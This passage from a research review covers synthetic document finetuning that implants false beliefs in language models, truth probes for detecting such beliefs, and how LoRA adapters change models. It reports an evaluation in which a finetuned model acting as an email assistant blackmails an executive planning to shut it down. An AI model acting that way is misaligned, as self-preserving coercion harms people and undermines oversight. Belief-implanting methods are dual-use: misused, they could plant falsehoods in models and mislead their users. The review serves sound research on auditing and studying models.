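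Longer reasoning did little to weaken the beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. They prompted it to think in up to 30 steps or for a simulated working day, and in other runs made it reason for a fixed number of tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced belief up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but still chose 450°F. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the beliefs are deep, but Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question what they believe.

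### Believing and playing along

An SDF model might also only pretend to believe a claim, and keep pretending when questioned. To test this, Slocum and colleagues instructed the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did. A harmless assistant has good reason to drop a pretence that would cause harm, so the SDF model was probably not just pretending.

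Whether a model learns a belief or a role seems to depend on how the training presents the claim. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every training document saying that it was synthetic and false. Models still came to believe all but the egregious claims about as strongly as before, even though the original model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. But when they trained models on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend, the belief disappeared once that prompt was removed. They suspect that this second kind of training changes a part of the model used for role-play and leaves its ordinary answers unaffected. They did not test this explanation directly, but the result shows that repeating false statements in training isn't enough to produce a belief.

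### What the standard truth probe misses

The behavioural tests distinguish SDF from prompting. Examining the models' internal representations might distinguish them more clearly, because a model that only goes along with a claim could still represent it as false.

A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true from false statements. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 200 statements about the categories to which things belong, for instance that a certain airline is a company. From the activation h at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

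p(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c))

where training sets the vector w and the constant c. The researchers then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, with either the false answer or the true one filled in. The model passed on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

For example, suppose w·h + c is 1.5 for "450°F" and −0.8 for "350°F". The probabilities are 0.82 and 0.31, so the model passes. If the value for "350°F" were 0.4, its probability would be 0.60 and the model would fail, although the probe would still give "450°F" the higher probability.

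In their summary, Slocum and colleagues treat a high error rate in standard truth probes as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted claims. But except on the most egregious claims, prompted models passed this test as well as SDF models did, even though many of them abandoned the same claims when challenged. The probe therefore can't distinguish a claim the model holds from one it is only going along with.

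The probe may be detecting whether a statement fits what the model is currently treating as true in the conversation. A system prompt can establish that temporarily, and a change to the weights can make it last. The prompted models' probe scores fell more than the SDF models' after researchers warned the models that they had been finetuned on something false, which fits this explanation. A truth probe is therefore more informative when the model has been given a reason to doubt the claim.

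The probe may not work well outside multiple-choice questions. On ordinary chat answers, it gave false claims high scores even in the original model, which had no implanted beliefs.

### A probe trained to catch implanted claims

The standard probe is trained only on ordinary statements, so it could miss a difference between implanted and genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues built an adversarial probe whose training data includes implanted claims. They used SDF to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

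The implanted true claims serve as a control. If every implanted claim were false, a probe could score well by detecting anything the model had recently learned from synthetic documents. With true claims included, the probe has to rely on something that implanted falsehoods share with each other but not with implanted truths. If it then flags a false claim that wasn't in the probe's training data, the model must represent that claim differently from true ones in a way a linear probe can detect.

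The adversarial probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Claims implanted by prompting or mechanistic editing did not escape detection in this way. For these plausible claims, the stricter adversarial probe therefore separates SDF from prompting, which the standard probe fails to do.

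The claims about events after the cutoff are weak evidence that SDF can replace existing knowledge, because the model had never learned what really happened. Some of the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were also so surprising that the false versions seemed more plausible from the start. The claims about the three earlier events are better evidence, since pretraining had given the model contrary information. But these are only three claims in one fairly small model, and a more flexible probe might still have detected them.

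An adversarial probe may flag a claim even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the probe responded to. Some of the features were about falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and wrong statements about geography. Others were about hypothetical situations, or about things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected that the documents presented the claims as unexpected. The model could still believe those claims, just as a person can believe a fact they remember as surprising.

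The researchers also trained a version of the probe without the implanted true claims, so that it could use any trace of synthetic training. This version detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, but it still mostly missed two of them and all the claims about later events. A capable model that knew about SDF might use the same traces to work out which of its beliefs researchers had implanted. When Slocum and colleagues asked SDF models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often did name the implanted claim, probably because the training documents had presented it as surprising. But knowing about SDF didn't seem to make models doubt the implanted claims, since training them on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before implanting the claims did not weaken their belief.

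### An adapter that makes models accept the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the slot. They then tested the model on claims that had not appeared in training. The adapter could not have stored these claims, so it could only have changed how the model treated information in the prompt.

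On simple questions, the model's belief in new claims rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Some of these answers named the prompt as their source, which suggests that the model was following an instruction. Excluding those answers, the rate was about 54% after 100 claims and 76% after 4,000. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the overall rate reached about 90%, but at most 20% of answers used the claim without naming the prompt, so most of the model's apparent belief was open deference to the prompt.

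Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the model kept asserting the claims when challenged. They asked it about a claim, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then said they had checked authoritative references and that it should correct itself. The original model, with the claim in its prompt, still asserted the claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations. The prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%, or 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using claims without naming their source. Models given ordinary SDF on a single claim kept asserting it more often than the prompt-conditioned model did.

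The implanted beliefs looked more firmly held in the model's activations than in its behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after the original model had read a claim in the slot, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. For the prompt-conditioned model, the averages were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens found almost no sign that it registered the false claims as false. Yet it failed to maintain them in about half of the conversations with pushback. Before reinforcement learning, the count for a claim had no clear relation to how often the model maintained it (rank correlation 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26).

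Part of the drop in the count may not reflect belief in particular claims. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt but outside the slot, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Training apparently made the models respond less to false statements in general. The reinforcement learning result needs similar caution, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the main measure of belief counts. A model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing its contents any more than before.

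### Beyond isolated facts

Training a model on confident documents about one false claim can make it more willing to accept other things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 Qwen3-8B models with ordinary SDF, each on a single false claim, and asked them whether various people, places and things were real. In one test, half of the items were invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8% for the invented items, while the SDF models gave it 34.3%. For the matching real items, the average stayed at about 95%. This general credulity could explain some of the robustness of SDF beliefs, though nobody has tested this link.

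Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and warn that their results may not extend to connected systems of belief or to values. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F will give different baking advice, but its aims in giving advice can stay the same.

Sutradhar and Roger ran a small test of whether claims about a model's own situation and goals could influence its behaviour. They put Qwen3.6-27B, after prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning, in a simulated office as an email assistant that learns an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when the slot contained a claim that the office was real and in 13 of 120 without that claim, which is not a clear difference. An ordinary system prompt instruction to put business results above ethics raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs, but stating that goal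 in the slot as a fact about the assistant raised it only to 14. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the slot's statements about its situation, because it could equally have been going along with them.

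## Whether adapters add new features or reuse old ones

A model that has learned to treat 450°F as the right oven temperature might have gained a new internal feature for that claim, or it might be using its existing features for ovens, temperatures and truth in a different way.

Whether a feature counts as new is partly a matter of degree. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so once a dictionary's features span that space, any direction an adapter writes is a combination of them. Researchers therefore usually call a feature new if no single feature in a dictionary for the base model points in nearly the same direction.

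Knowing whether an adapter adds new features or reuses old ones wouldn't show whether it changes style or policy, because that depends on how the later layers respond. In the coin toss example, an adapter could push along a direction that the base model already uses for accepting gambles. It would add no new feature, but the model would start taking risks it used to refuse. Another adapter could write a direction unlike anything in the base model's dictionary and only make replies end with a company slogan. The number of directions isn't a good guide either, because Wang and colleagues changed a model's attitude to risk with a single direction.

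### A dictionary of differences

Prasanth K makes the most direct claim that LoRA adapters write something new. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. It then ran the base and adapted models on 2,000 prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base

For each rank, at six layers, Prasanth K trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This gave 24 dictionaries with 16,384 features each. The comparison was with Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for the base model, also with 16,384 features per layer. Each feature d_i in a difference dictionary got a score equal to its highest cosine similarity with any base feature g_j:

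s_i = max_j cos(d_i, g_j)

The median score was about 0.066, and at most 0.02% of features scored above 0.7. Prasanth K also took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means the directions are perpendicular. The mean angle was about 74° at every rank.

Prasanth K concludes that adapters work in a part of the activation space largely separate from the base model's features. If so, a safety audit that relied on a dictionary of those features could miss what an adapter added.

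### What chance predicts

Prasanth K compares these similarities with an expected value of about zero for random vectors. That is right for a single pair of vectors, but each score is the largest of 16,384 cosines. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√3584, or 0.0167. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the median m of the largest of 16,384 such cosines satisfies

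Φ(m/0.0167)^16384 = 1/2

The probability that a single cosine exceeds m must then be about 0.000042, which puts m at 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.066 (3.93 × 0.0167). A dictionary of random directions would therefore produce the median that Prasanth K reports.

The angles are also close to what chance would produce. The principal angles between two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space average about 77°, and about three quarters of them exceed 70°. In the study, 66% of the angles did. (The chance figures were calculated for this report and don't come from the study.) If anything, the adapter's subspace is slightly closer to the base model's than a random one would be.

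The clearest departure from chance also suggests reuse. In the reported dictionaries, 0.2% to 0.6% of the features, or roughly 40 to 100 per dictionary, had a cosine above 0.3 with some base feature. A random direction would almost never exceed 0.3, which is 18 standard deviations from zero.

These results don't rule out the possibility that the adapters add new features. There is no reason to expect a new feature to lie near an old one, so it would score much like a random direction. A poorly trained dictionary could give the same result, because a feature that never activates during training gets no useful signal from the data and can stay near its random starting direction. The scores therefore can't be used to tell a new feature from one that was barely trained.

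Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model as a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that some features had a close counterpart in a second dictionary, while the best match for others was nearly unrelated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures how often a feature reappears across random starts and counts a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, the same cut-off Prasanth K uses for a shared feature. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a feature is new.

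Two dictionaries for the base model would still probably share far more than 0.02% of their features. But the overlap could be this low simply because one dictionary was trained on whole activations and the other on differences. A better control would steer the base model along one of its own features and train a dictionary on the resulting differences. If the method also classified those features as new, it could not detect reuse.

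### Why the base dictionary fails

The strongest-looking evidence for new features is that the base model's dictionary could not rebuild the differences. Prasanth K measured the error relative to the length of the difference:

ε = ‖h_Δ − ĥ_Δ‖ / ‖h_Δ‖

The base dictionary's error ranged from 1.13 to 2.46, so at every layer and rank it did worse than an output of all zeros, which would give an error of 1.

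But the base dictionary was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and encoding the difference between two activations doesn't give the same result as encoding each one and subtracting. Suppose the encoder computes a raw value of 22 for some base feature and the bias subtracts 10, so the feature's activation is 12. If the adapter raises the raw value to 25, the activation rises to 15, which is reuse of an old feature. If the encoder is given only the difference, the raw value is 3, subtracting 10 makes it negative, and ReLU sets it to zero, so the reuse doesn't show up.

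A feature that the adapter turns down is lost in the same way. The cosine scores have a related problem because they use the largest signed cosine. If the adapter suppresses a base feature, the difference feature might point exactly opposite to it, and can then count as unmatched.

The base dictionary also adds a fixed vector to everything it rebuilds. At layer 5, the rank-4 adapter's average difference had a length of 18. If the fixed vector had a length of 40 (an invented figure), was perpendicular to the difference and made up the whole output, the error would be √(18² + 40²)/18, or about 2.4. This example fits the pattern in the results, where the errors were largest at layer 5 and the differences were smallest there.

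The difference dictionaries did much better on held-out text, with errors of 0.34 to 0.65, so the differences have a regular structure. That structure isn't necessarily new, because a dictionary should do better on the kind of data it was trained on than a dictionary trained on another kind.

By layer 38, the difference h_Δ includes both the adapter's output, BAx, and the responses of frozen MLPs to changed inputs, although Prasanth K equates h_Δ with BAx alone. The frozen MLPs write these responses to the residual stream with their original weights, so some of the apparently new structure may come from the frozen model.

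A more basic problem is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts. Prasanth K calls this the study's main limitation because it ruled out a steering test. The dictionaries therefore describe a change in activations that had no visible effect on behaviour.

### Other ways to compare two models

One way to avoid the problem with differences is to run each model's full activations through the base dictionary and compare the results. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) does this for Gemma 3 1B after full finetuning on four tasks. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's layer 22 activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity of the dictionary's feature activations was only 0.557. After training on refusals, the figures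 were 0.980 and 0.707.

If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector. Chopra nevertheless treats the high similarity of the raw activations as a sign that little seems to have changed on the surface. The lower figures suggest that finetuning changed which old features were active and how strongly. They don't rule out new features, because a fixed dictionary can represent changes only through the features it already contains.

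A crosscoder avoids this limit by fitting a single dictionary to both models, in which each feature has a separate direction for rebuilding each model's activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives each feature a score near 1 if only the base model has it and near 0.5 if both models do. A feature that only the finetuned model has should score near 0.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with difference dictionaries on SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 960 numbers per activation. The crosscoder receives the activations of both the base and finetuned models, 1,920 numbers in total, while the difference dictionary receives only the 960 differences between them. Taking the difference discards information needed to recognise reuse. If finetuning makes the model activate an old direction on a new kind of text, the difference contains that direction, just as it would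 if the direction were new. To tell the two cases apart, researchers also need to know how the base model uses the direction on other texts.

### Random directions that work

An adapter's output directions may not need to be closely related to the base model's features. In *Direction or Magnitude?*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, then froze its directions and retrained only their strengths, one number for each of 196 matrices. The retrained adapter averaged 88.7% accuracy on eight commonsense tests, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary adapter, which has 2.5 million trainable numbers. This shows that the strengths are easy to relearn once training has found good directions, but it doesn't show that the directions are unimportant.

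In the second, more informative method, the adapter reads along the model's own main activation directions on the task and writes along combinations of fixed random vectors. Training adjusts only the coefficients of these combinations. With 2,048 coefficients per matrix, accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 88.8% for an ordinary rank-8 adapter.

Random vectors can work because a combination of many of them can point partly towards almost any direction. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best combination of 256 random vectors has a cosine of about √(256/3584), or 0.27, with any chosen target direction. An adapter built this way could push the model along a useful direction the base model already has, even though most of the adapter's output pointed elsewhere. Prasanth K's comparison would class that output as only weakly aligned with the base model, because its cosine is below 0.3, even though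 the change in behaviour could come entirely from the existing direction.

That explanation is possible, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the old directions caused the gains. Still, their results make it hard to infer anything about behaviour from how unfamiliar an adapter's output looks.

### Reading a rank-one adapter

A rank-one adapter is easier to examine without training a dictionary first. The one that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained on worked solutions recovered most of the gain from full finetuning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, against 92.2% with full finetuning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 58.1%, against 59.1%. The adapter recovered the smallest share of the gain on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where it solved eight more than the original model, against eleven more with full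 finetuning.

The adapter changed seven matrices in each of 64 layers, giving 448 components, each with a single activity value at every token. Ward, Riechers and Shai collected the texts on which each component was most active and asked a language model to describe what those texts had in common. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to the numbers that mark positions in molecules.

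The components had a single clear meaning about as often as ordinary MLP neurons did, but they responded more often to features such as mathematical symbols and turns in an argument. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together. About 2,000 of its features were usable, and the language model rated 62% of them as having a single clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual components.

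These labels describe what the adapter reads. It reads the frozen model's activations, plus whatever its earlier layers have added, so a component that detects a variable or a hesitation probably relies on information the model already represented. A new feature would appear in what the adapter writes, and the labels give little information about that.

Steering could have tested the write vectors, but the attempts were inconclusive and mostly produced the word "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that even random noise in a reasoning model's activations noticeably increased its use of "Wait". A model trained to reason may respond to many kinds of disturbance by stopping to reconsider, so very strong steering could produce the word regardless of what the steering direction represents.

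Removing parts of the adapter gave clearer results. Without the attention components, the model did worse than with the full adapter but still better than the original model. Without the MLP components, performance dropped sharply, falling below the original model's on one of the three tests. The MLP changes therefore caused much of the improvement. However, the two sets of components were trained to work together, and the drop below the original model suggests that the attention components do harm on their own. The size of the drop may therefore overstate what the MLP components would achieve alone.

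### Which components carry the effect

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) applied path patching to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Path patching traces an effect through a model by intervening on one component at a time. They trained rank-8 adapters on four datasets: Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks, and Dolly, which contains general requests written by people. The adapters changed only the query, key and value matrices, so the MLPs had no adapters.

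The researchers scored each component by disabling it and measuring the change in the probability of the adapted model's preferred next token. If disabling one MLP lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.65, the MLP scores 0.15. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total score and attention for 41.6%, with very similar shares on all four datasets.

An adapter can affect an MLP that has no adapter of its own, because changes in attention alter the MLP's input. But disabling a whole MLP also removes everything it did before finetuning. Zuo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on three of the datasets, replacing each block's output with its output when the adapter was switched off. The MLP share was 62% to 64%. A reference measurement on the model without LoRA gave 56% to 60%, so most of the MLPs' apparent dominance was already present in the base model. The adapters added about 4 to 6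 percentage points.

The results for the attention matrices are easier to interpret, because the researchers switched off the adapter on one kind of matrix and kept the other two. The value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. Values determine what a head copies from the tokens it attends to, so the adapters apparently changed what attention copies somewhat more than which tokens it attends to. The score doesn't distinguish between copying information in a new direction and copying an old feature at a different strength.

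The most important layers also varied with the dataset. Zuo and colleagues picked the seven highest-scoring of the 24 layers for each dataset. The selections for Chinese and English instructions shared six layers, but those for English instructions and programming shared only the model's first three. These differences may partly reflect which layers the base model already uses for each kind of text, rather than what the adapter learned, because the layer scores correlated strongly with how important each layer was before finetuning (rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.89 across five adapters).

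These interventions provide causal evidence, since switching off a component changed the model's predictions. But they don't separate style from policy, because a change from "Here" to "Sure" can produce the same score as a change from "yes" to "no".

### An old direction with a new use

The best causal evidence for reuse comes from a study that didn't use a LoRA adapter. Ward, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version finetuned to reason. The finetuned version often backtracks, abandoning one approach to a problem and trying another. The researchers wanted to know whether the base model already contained the signal for backtracking.

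They gave both models the same reasoning texts and collected activations from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack began. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning texts from the average before a backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Adding the base model's direction to the finetuned model's activations reliably made the finetuned model backtrack, about as well as its own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The direction existed before finetuning, but only the finetuned model used it to trigger backtracking. The direction did not simply make the word "Wait" more likely, since it had no significant positive projection onto the output directions for backtracking words.

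The direction is only part of the explanation, because it was present throughout much of the text and did not reliably predict when the model would backtrack. The researchers also tested only one pair of models and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", which could pick up a habit of speech. Still, the experiment shows how finetuning can build a new behaviour on a representation the model already had.

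There is no comparable evidence that LoRA adapters add new features. The evidence so far is geometric, and the main measurements are close to what chance would produce. A causal test would split an adapter's output into the part that the base model's features can explain and the part they can't, then remove each in turn. If the model's choices changed when the unexplained part was removed, but not when the explained part was, the adapter would have added something that affects those choices.

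## Whether low rank limits what can be learned

If adapters mostly redirect what a model already represents, they may teach a preference or a tone well but teach a procedure poorly, because the right action in a procedure depends on everything that has happened so far. LoRA could then make a model sound like a competent agent without teaching it to do the job. The strongest evidence for this comes from a comparison of LoRA with full finetuning on customer service tasks.

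### Procedures with branches

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) wrote three procedures as flowcharts. In the first, for booking travel, an agent collects a customer's preferences, offers destinations, negotiates and makes a booking. At three points the next step depends on the conversation, such as whether the customer has given enough information. The flowchart has 14 steps and, ignoring loops, 86 routes through it. The second procedure, for supporting Zoom users, is about as complex, with 60 routes. The third, for insurance claims, has 55 steps and 2,381 routes.

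Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote training conversations that followed these routes, with 1,912 for travel, 6,264 for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance. The models were trained only on the dialogue, so they had to work out the rules from examples. Dennis and colleagues used a Qwen model with three billion weights for travel and one with eight billion for Zoom and insurance. Each finetuned model then talked to 200 simulated customers, and Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The most important was task success, which required the agent to handle every decision point correctly and finish in an appropriate place.

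On travel booking, full finetuning scored 4.11 for task success, while LoRA adapters of rank 16, 32, 64 and 128 scored 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10. Yet 95.5% to 99% of the LoRA conversations reached some kind of ending. The adapted models could carry on a booking conversation, but they skipped decision points, failed to ask for required information or finished too early.

The LoRA models were also better at predicting text. Dennis and colleagues measured loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of held-out conversations, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The rank-32 adapter's lowest loss was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full finetuning. They conclude that the adapter had learned the wording more precisely without learning which action each situation calls for.

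For example, suppose one token in a 100-token reply determines which branch the agent takes. Model A's loss is 0.08 lower than model B's on each of the other 99 tokens, but A gives the correct branch a probability of 0.1, while B gives it 0.9. A's total loss is 7.9 lower on the other tokens and only ln 9, or 2.2, higher on the branch token, so A has the lower average loss even though it takes the wrong branch nine times out of ten.

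Dennis and colleagues explain the failure by the size and shape of the weight change that full finetuning makes. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors v, and the singular values σ give the size of each piece, largest first. The best rank-r approximation keeps the first r pieces, and its share of the squared Frobenius norm is

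E_r = (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

E₁₂₈ averaged between 43% and 51% for the weight changes from full finetuning, depending on the procedure. No rank-128 adapter could reproduce a larger share of these changes. Dennis and colleagues therefore argue that a different optimiser or learning rate couldn't remove this limit on LoRA.

### Other explanations for the gap

To check Claude's scores, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same conversations with the same instructions. The table gives task success.

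| Procedure | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Travel | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Zoom | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| Insurance | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Both judges scored full finetuning higher every time, so the gap is probably real, but their scores differ a lot on its size. Averaged over all five criteria, the gap on Zoom at rank 32 was 0.90 in Claude's scores and 0.22 in GPT-4.1's. Zoom also had a larger model than travel and more than three times as many training conversations. Perhaps LoRA needs more examples of a procedure rather than more rank.

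The training set-up is a bigger concern. Dennis and colleagues used only one learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) for LoRA. They argue that another rate wouldn't have helped, because LoRA's held-out loss reached its minimum after three passes through the data and then rose. That is good evidence that the adapters weren't trained too little, but they may have been trained too much. The LoRA runs on travel lasted for 20 passes. The team describes choosing the fully finetuned model by its held-out loss, but doesn't mention doing the same for the adapters. If they tested the adapters after all 20 passes, overfitting could account for part of the gap.

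The learning rate could also explain why travel scores fell at higher ranks. Dennis and colleagues set α to 2r, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2 for every rank. With α tied to the rank in this way, the best learning rate depends on the rank, according to Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, and lower ranks need higher rates. A rate that suits rank 16 may therefore be too high for rank 128. (On Zoom and insurance, however, rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32.)

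The weight analysis doesn't settle whether low rank limits learning, because the size of a weight change doesn't measure its effect. Suppose full finetuning adds one useful direction with a singular value of 10 and 1,000 useless ones with singular values of 0.5. The useful direction has 100/(100 + 250), or 29%, of the squared norm, but an adapter that captured only this direction would lose nothing useful. In the travel results, task success fell when the rank rose from 32 to 128, even though the share an adapter could capture rose from 22% to 43%.

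A different low-rank change may also teach the same procedure, so an adapter doesn't have to copy the solution that full finetuning finds. A more direct test would reduce the full weight change to its 128 largest components and check whether the model still follows the flowchart. Dennis and colleagues don't report such a test.

### When LoRA matches full finetuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full finetuning and reached a much more favourable conclusion about LoRA. It trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full finetuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened.

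According to Thinking Machines, LoRA matches full finetuning if the adapters cover all the layers, especially the MLPs, and have enough parameters to hold the information in the training data. Attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number of parameters. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full finetuning. In some settings, large batches (the groups of examples processed before each weight update) reduced LoRA's performance more than full finetuning's, and raising the rank didn't fix this.

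Dennis and colleagues' experiment seems to meet both conditions. Their adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices, and the smallest had 13 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest adapter could hold 26 million bits, or 13,600 for each travel conversation. Even at 2 bits per token, the conversations would have to average 6,800 tokens to fill it. They ran only 4 to 17 turns and were surely much shorter, so a lack of storage is unlikely to be the problem.

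Both studies used a learning rate for LoRA ten times that for full finetuning, and in both, LoRA predicted text about as well as full finetuning or better. But Thinking Machines judged its supervised finetuning by loss and concluded that LoRA matches full finetuning, while Dennis and colleagues found that models with lower loss behaved much worse. Even if rank didn't cause the failure on travel booking, the result shows that equal loss is weak evidence that two models will act the same way.

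Thinking Machines measured behaviour in its reinforcement learning experiments. Rank-one adapters for Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full finetuning on two sets of maths problems. On a larger and harder set, a Qwen model improved almost identically with adapters and with full finetuning, and both methods produced models that backtracked and checked their own work. These results, and the success of the rank-one reasoning adapter that Ward and colleagues trained, make it unlikely that all multi-step behaviour needs a high rank. But the models' pretraining data probably included a lot of worked mathematics and nothing about the branching rules of an invented insurance company, so the results may not carry over to learning such rules.

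Thinking Machines had expected this result because reinforcement learning supplies so little information. In the kind it used, a model writes a whole solution and receives one reward at the end. The training update is

G = S × Adv

where S depends only on what the model wrote, and the advantage Adv is a single number that says how much better the reward was than usual. Everything the update reveals about which behaviour earns rewards has to come through Adv. If Adv can take B different values, one solution supplies at most log₂ B bits, however many thousands of tokens it contains. With 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and about 1 bit per attempt, training supplies some 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, so it has plenty of room.

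The estimate is an upper limit and applies only to this family of training methods. A model that never earns a reward, for example, gets no information. But a few bits can still change a policy greatly, as when one bit reversed 1,000 choices between gambles in the earlier example. Low rank alone is unlikely to stop developers from using reinforcement learning to shape how a model decides.

### Intruder dimensions

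LoRA and full finetuning can reach the same score on a task and still produce different models. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Full finetuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing vectors, while LoRA added large new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

To find them, they computed the SVD of the original matrix and of the finetuned one. They took the ten finetuned singular vectors with the largest singular values and compared each with every original singular vector. A finetuned vector y_j is an intruder if even its closest match x_i among the originals falls below a chosen threshold ε:

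max_i cos(y_j, x_i) < ε

An intruder is still a combination of the original matrix's singular vectors, so the direction isn't entirely new. An intruder spread evenly over 100 of those vectors has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. Finetuning turns this particular mixture into one of the matrix's top singular vectors.

In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics. Fully finetuned models had almost none. To see what intruders do, they changed the size of the largest one in each matrix after training:

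W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the change from finetuning. Setting λ = 1 leaves the finetuned matrix unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar size instead increased forgetting. So the intruders caused part of the forgetting, and keeping them at full strength did little for the new task.

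This is further reason to doubt that the squared norm of a weight change shows what a task requires. Shuttleworth and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the changes, which measures how many directions they are spread over, and found that it couldn't explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full finetuning. Dennis and colleagues used the same kind of measure to support their argument.

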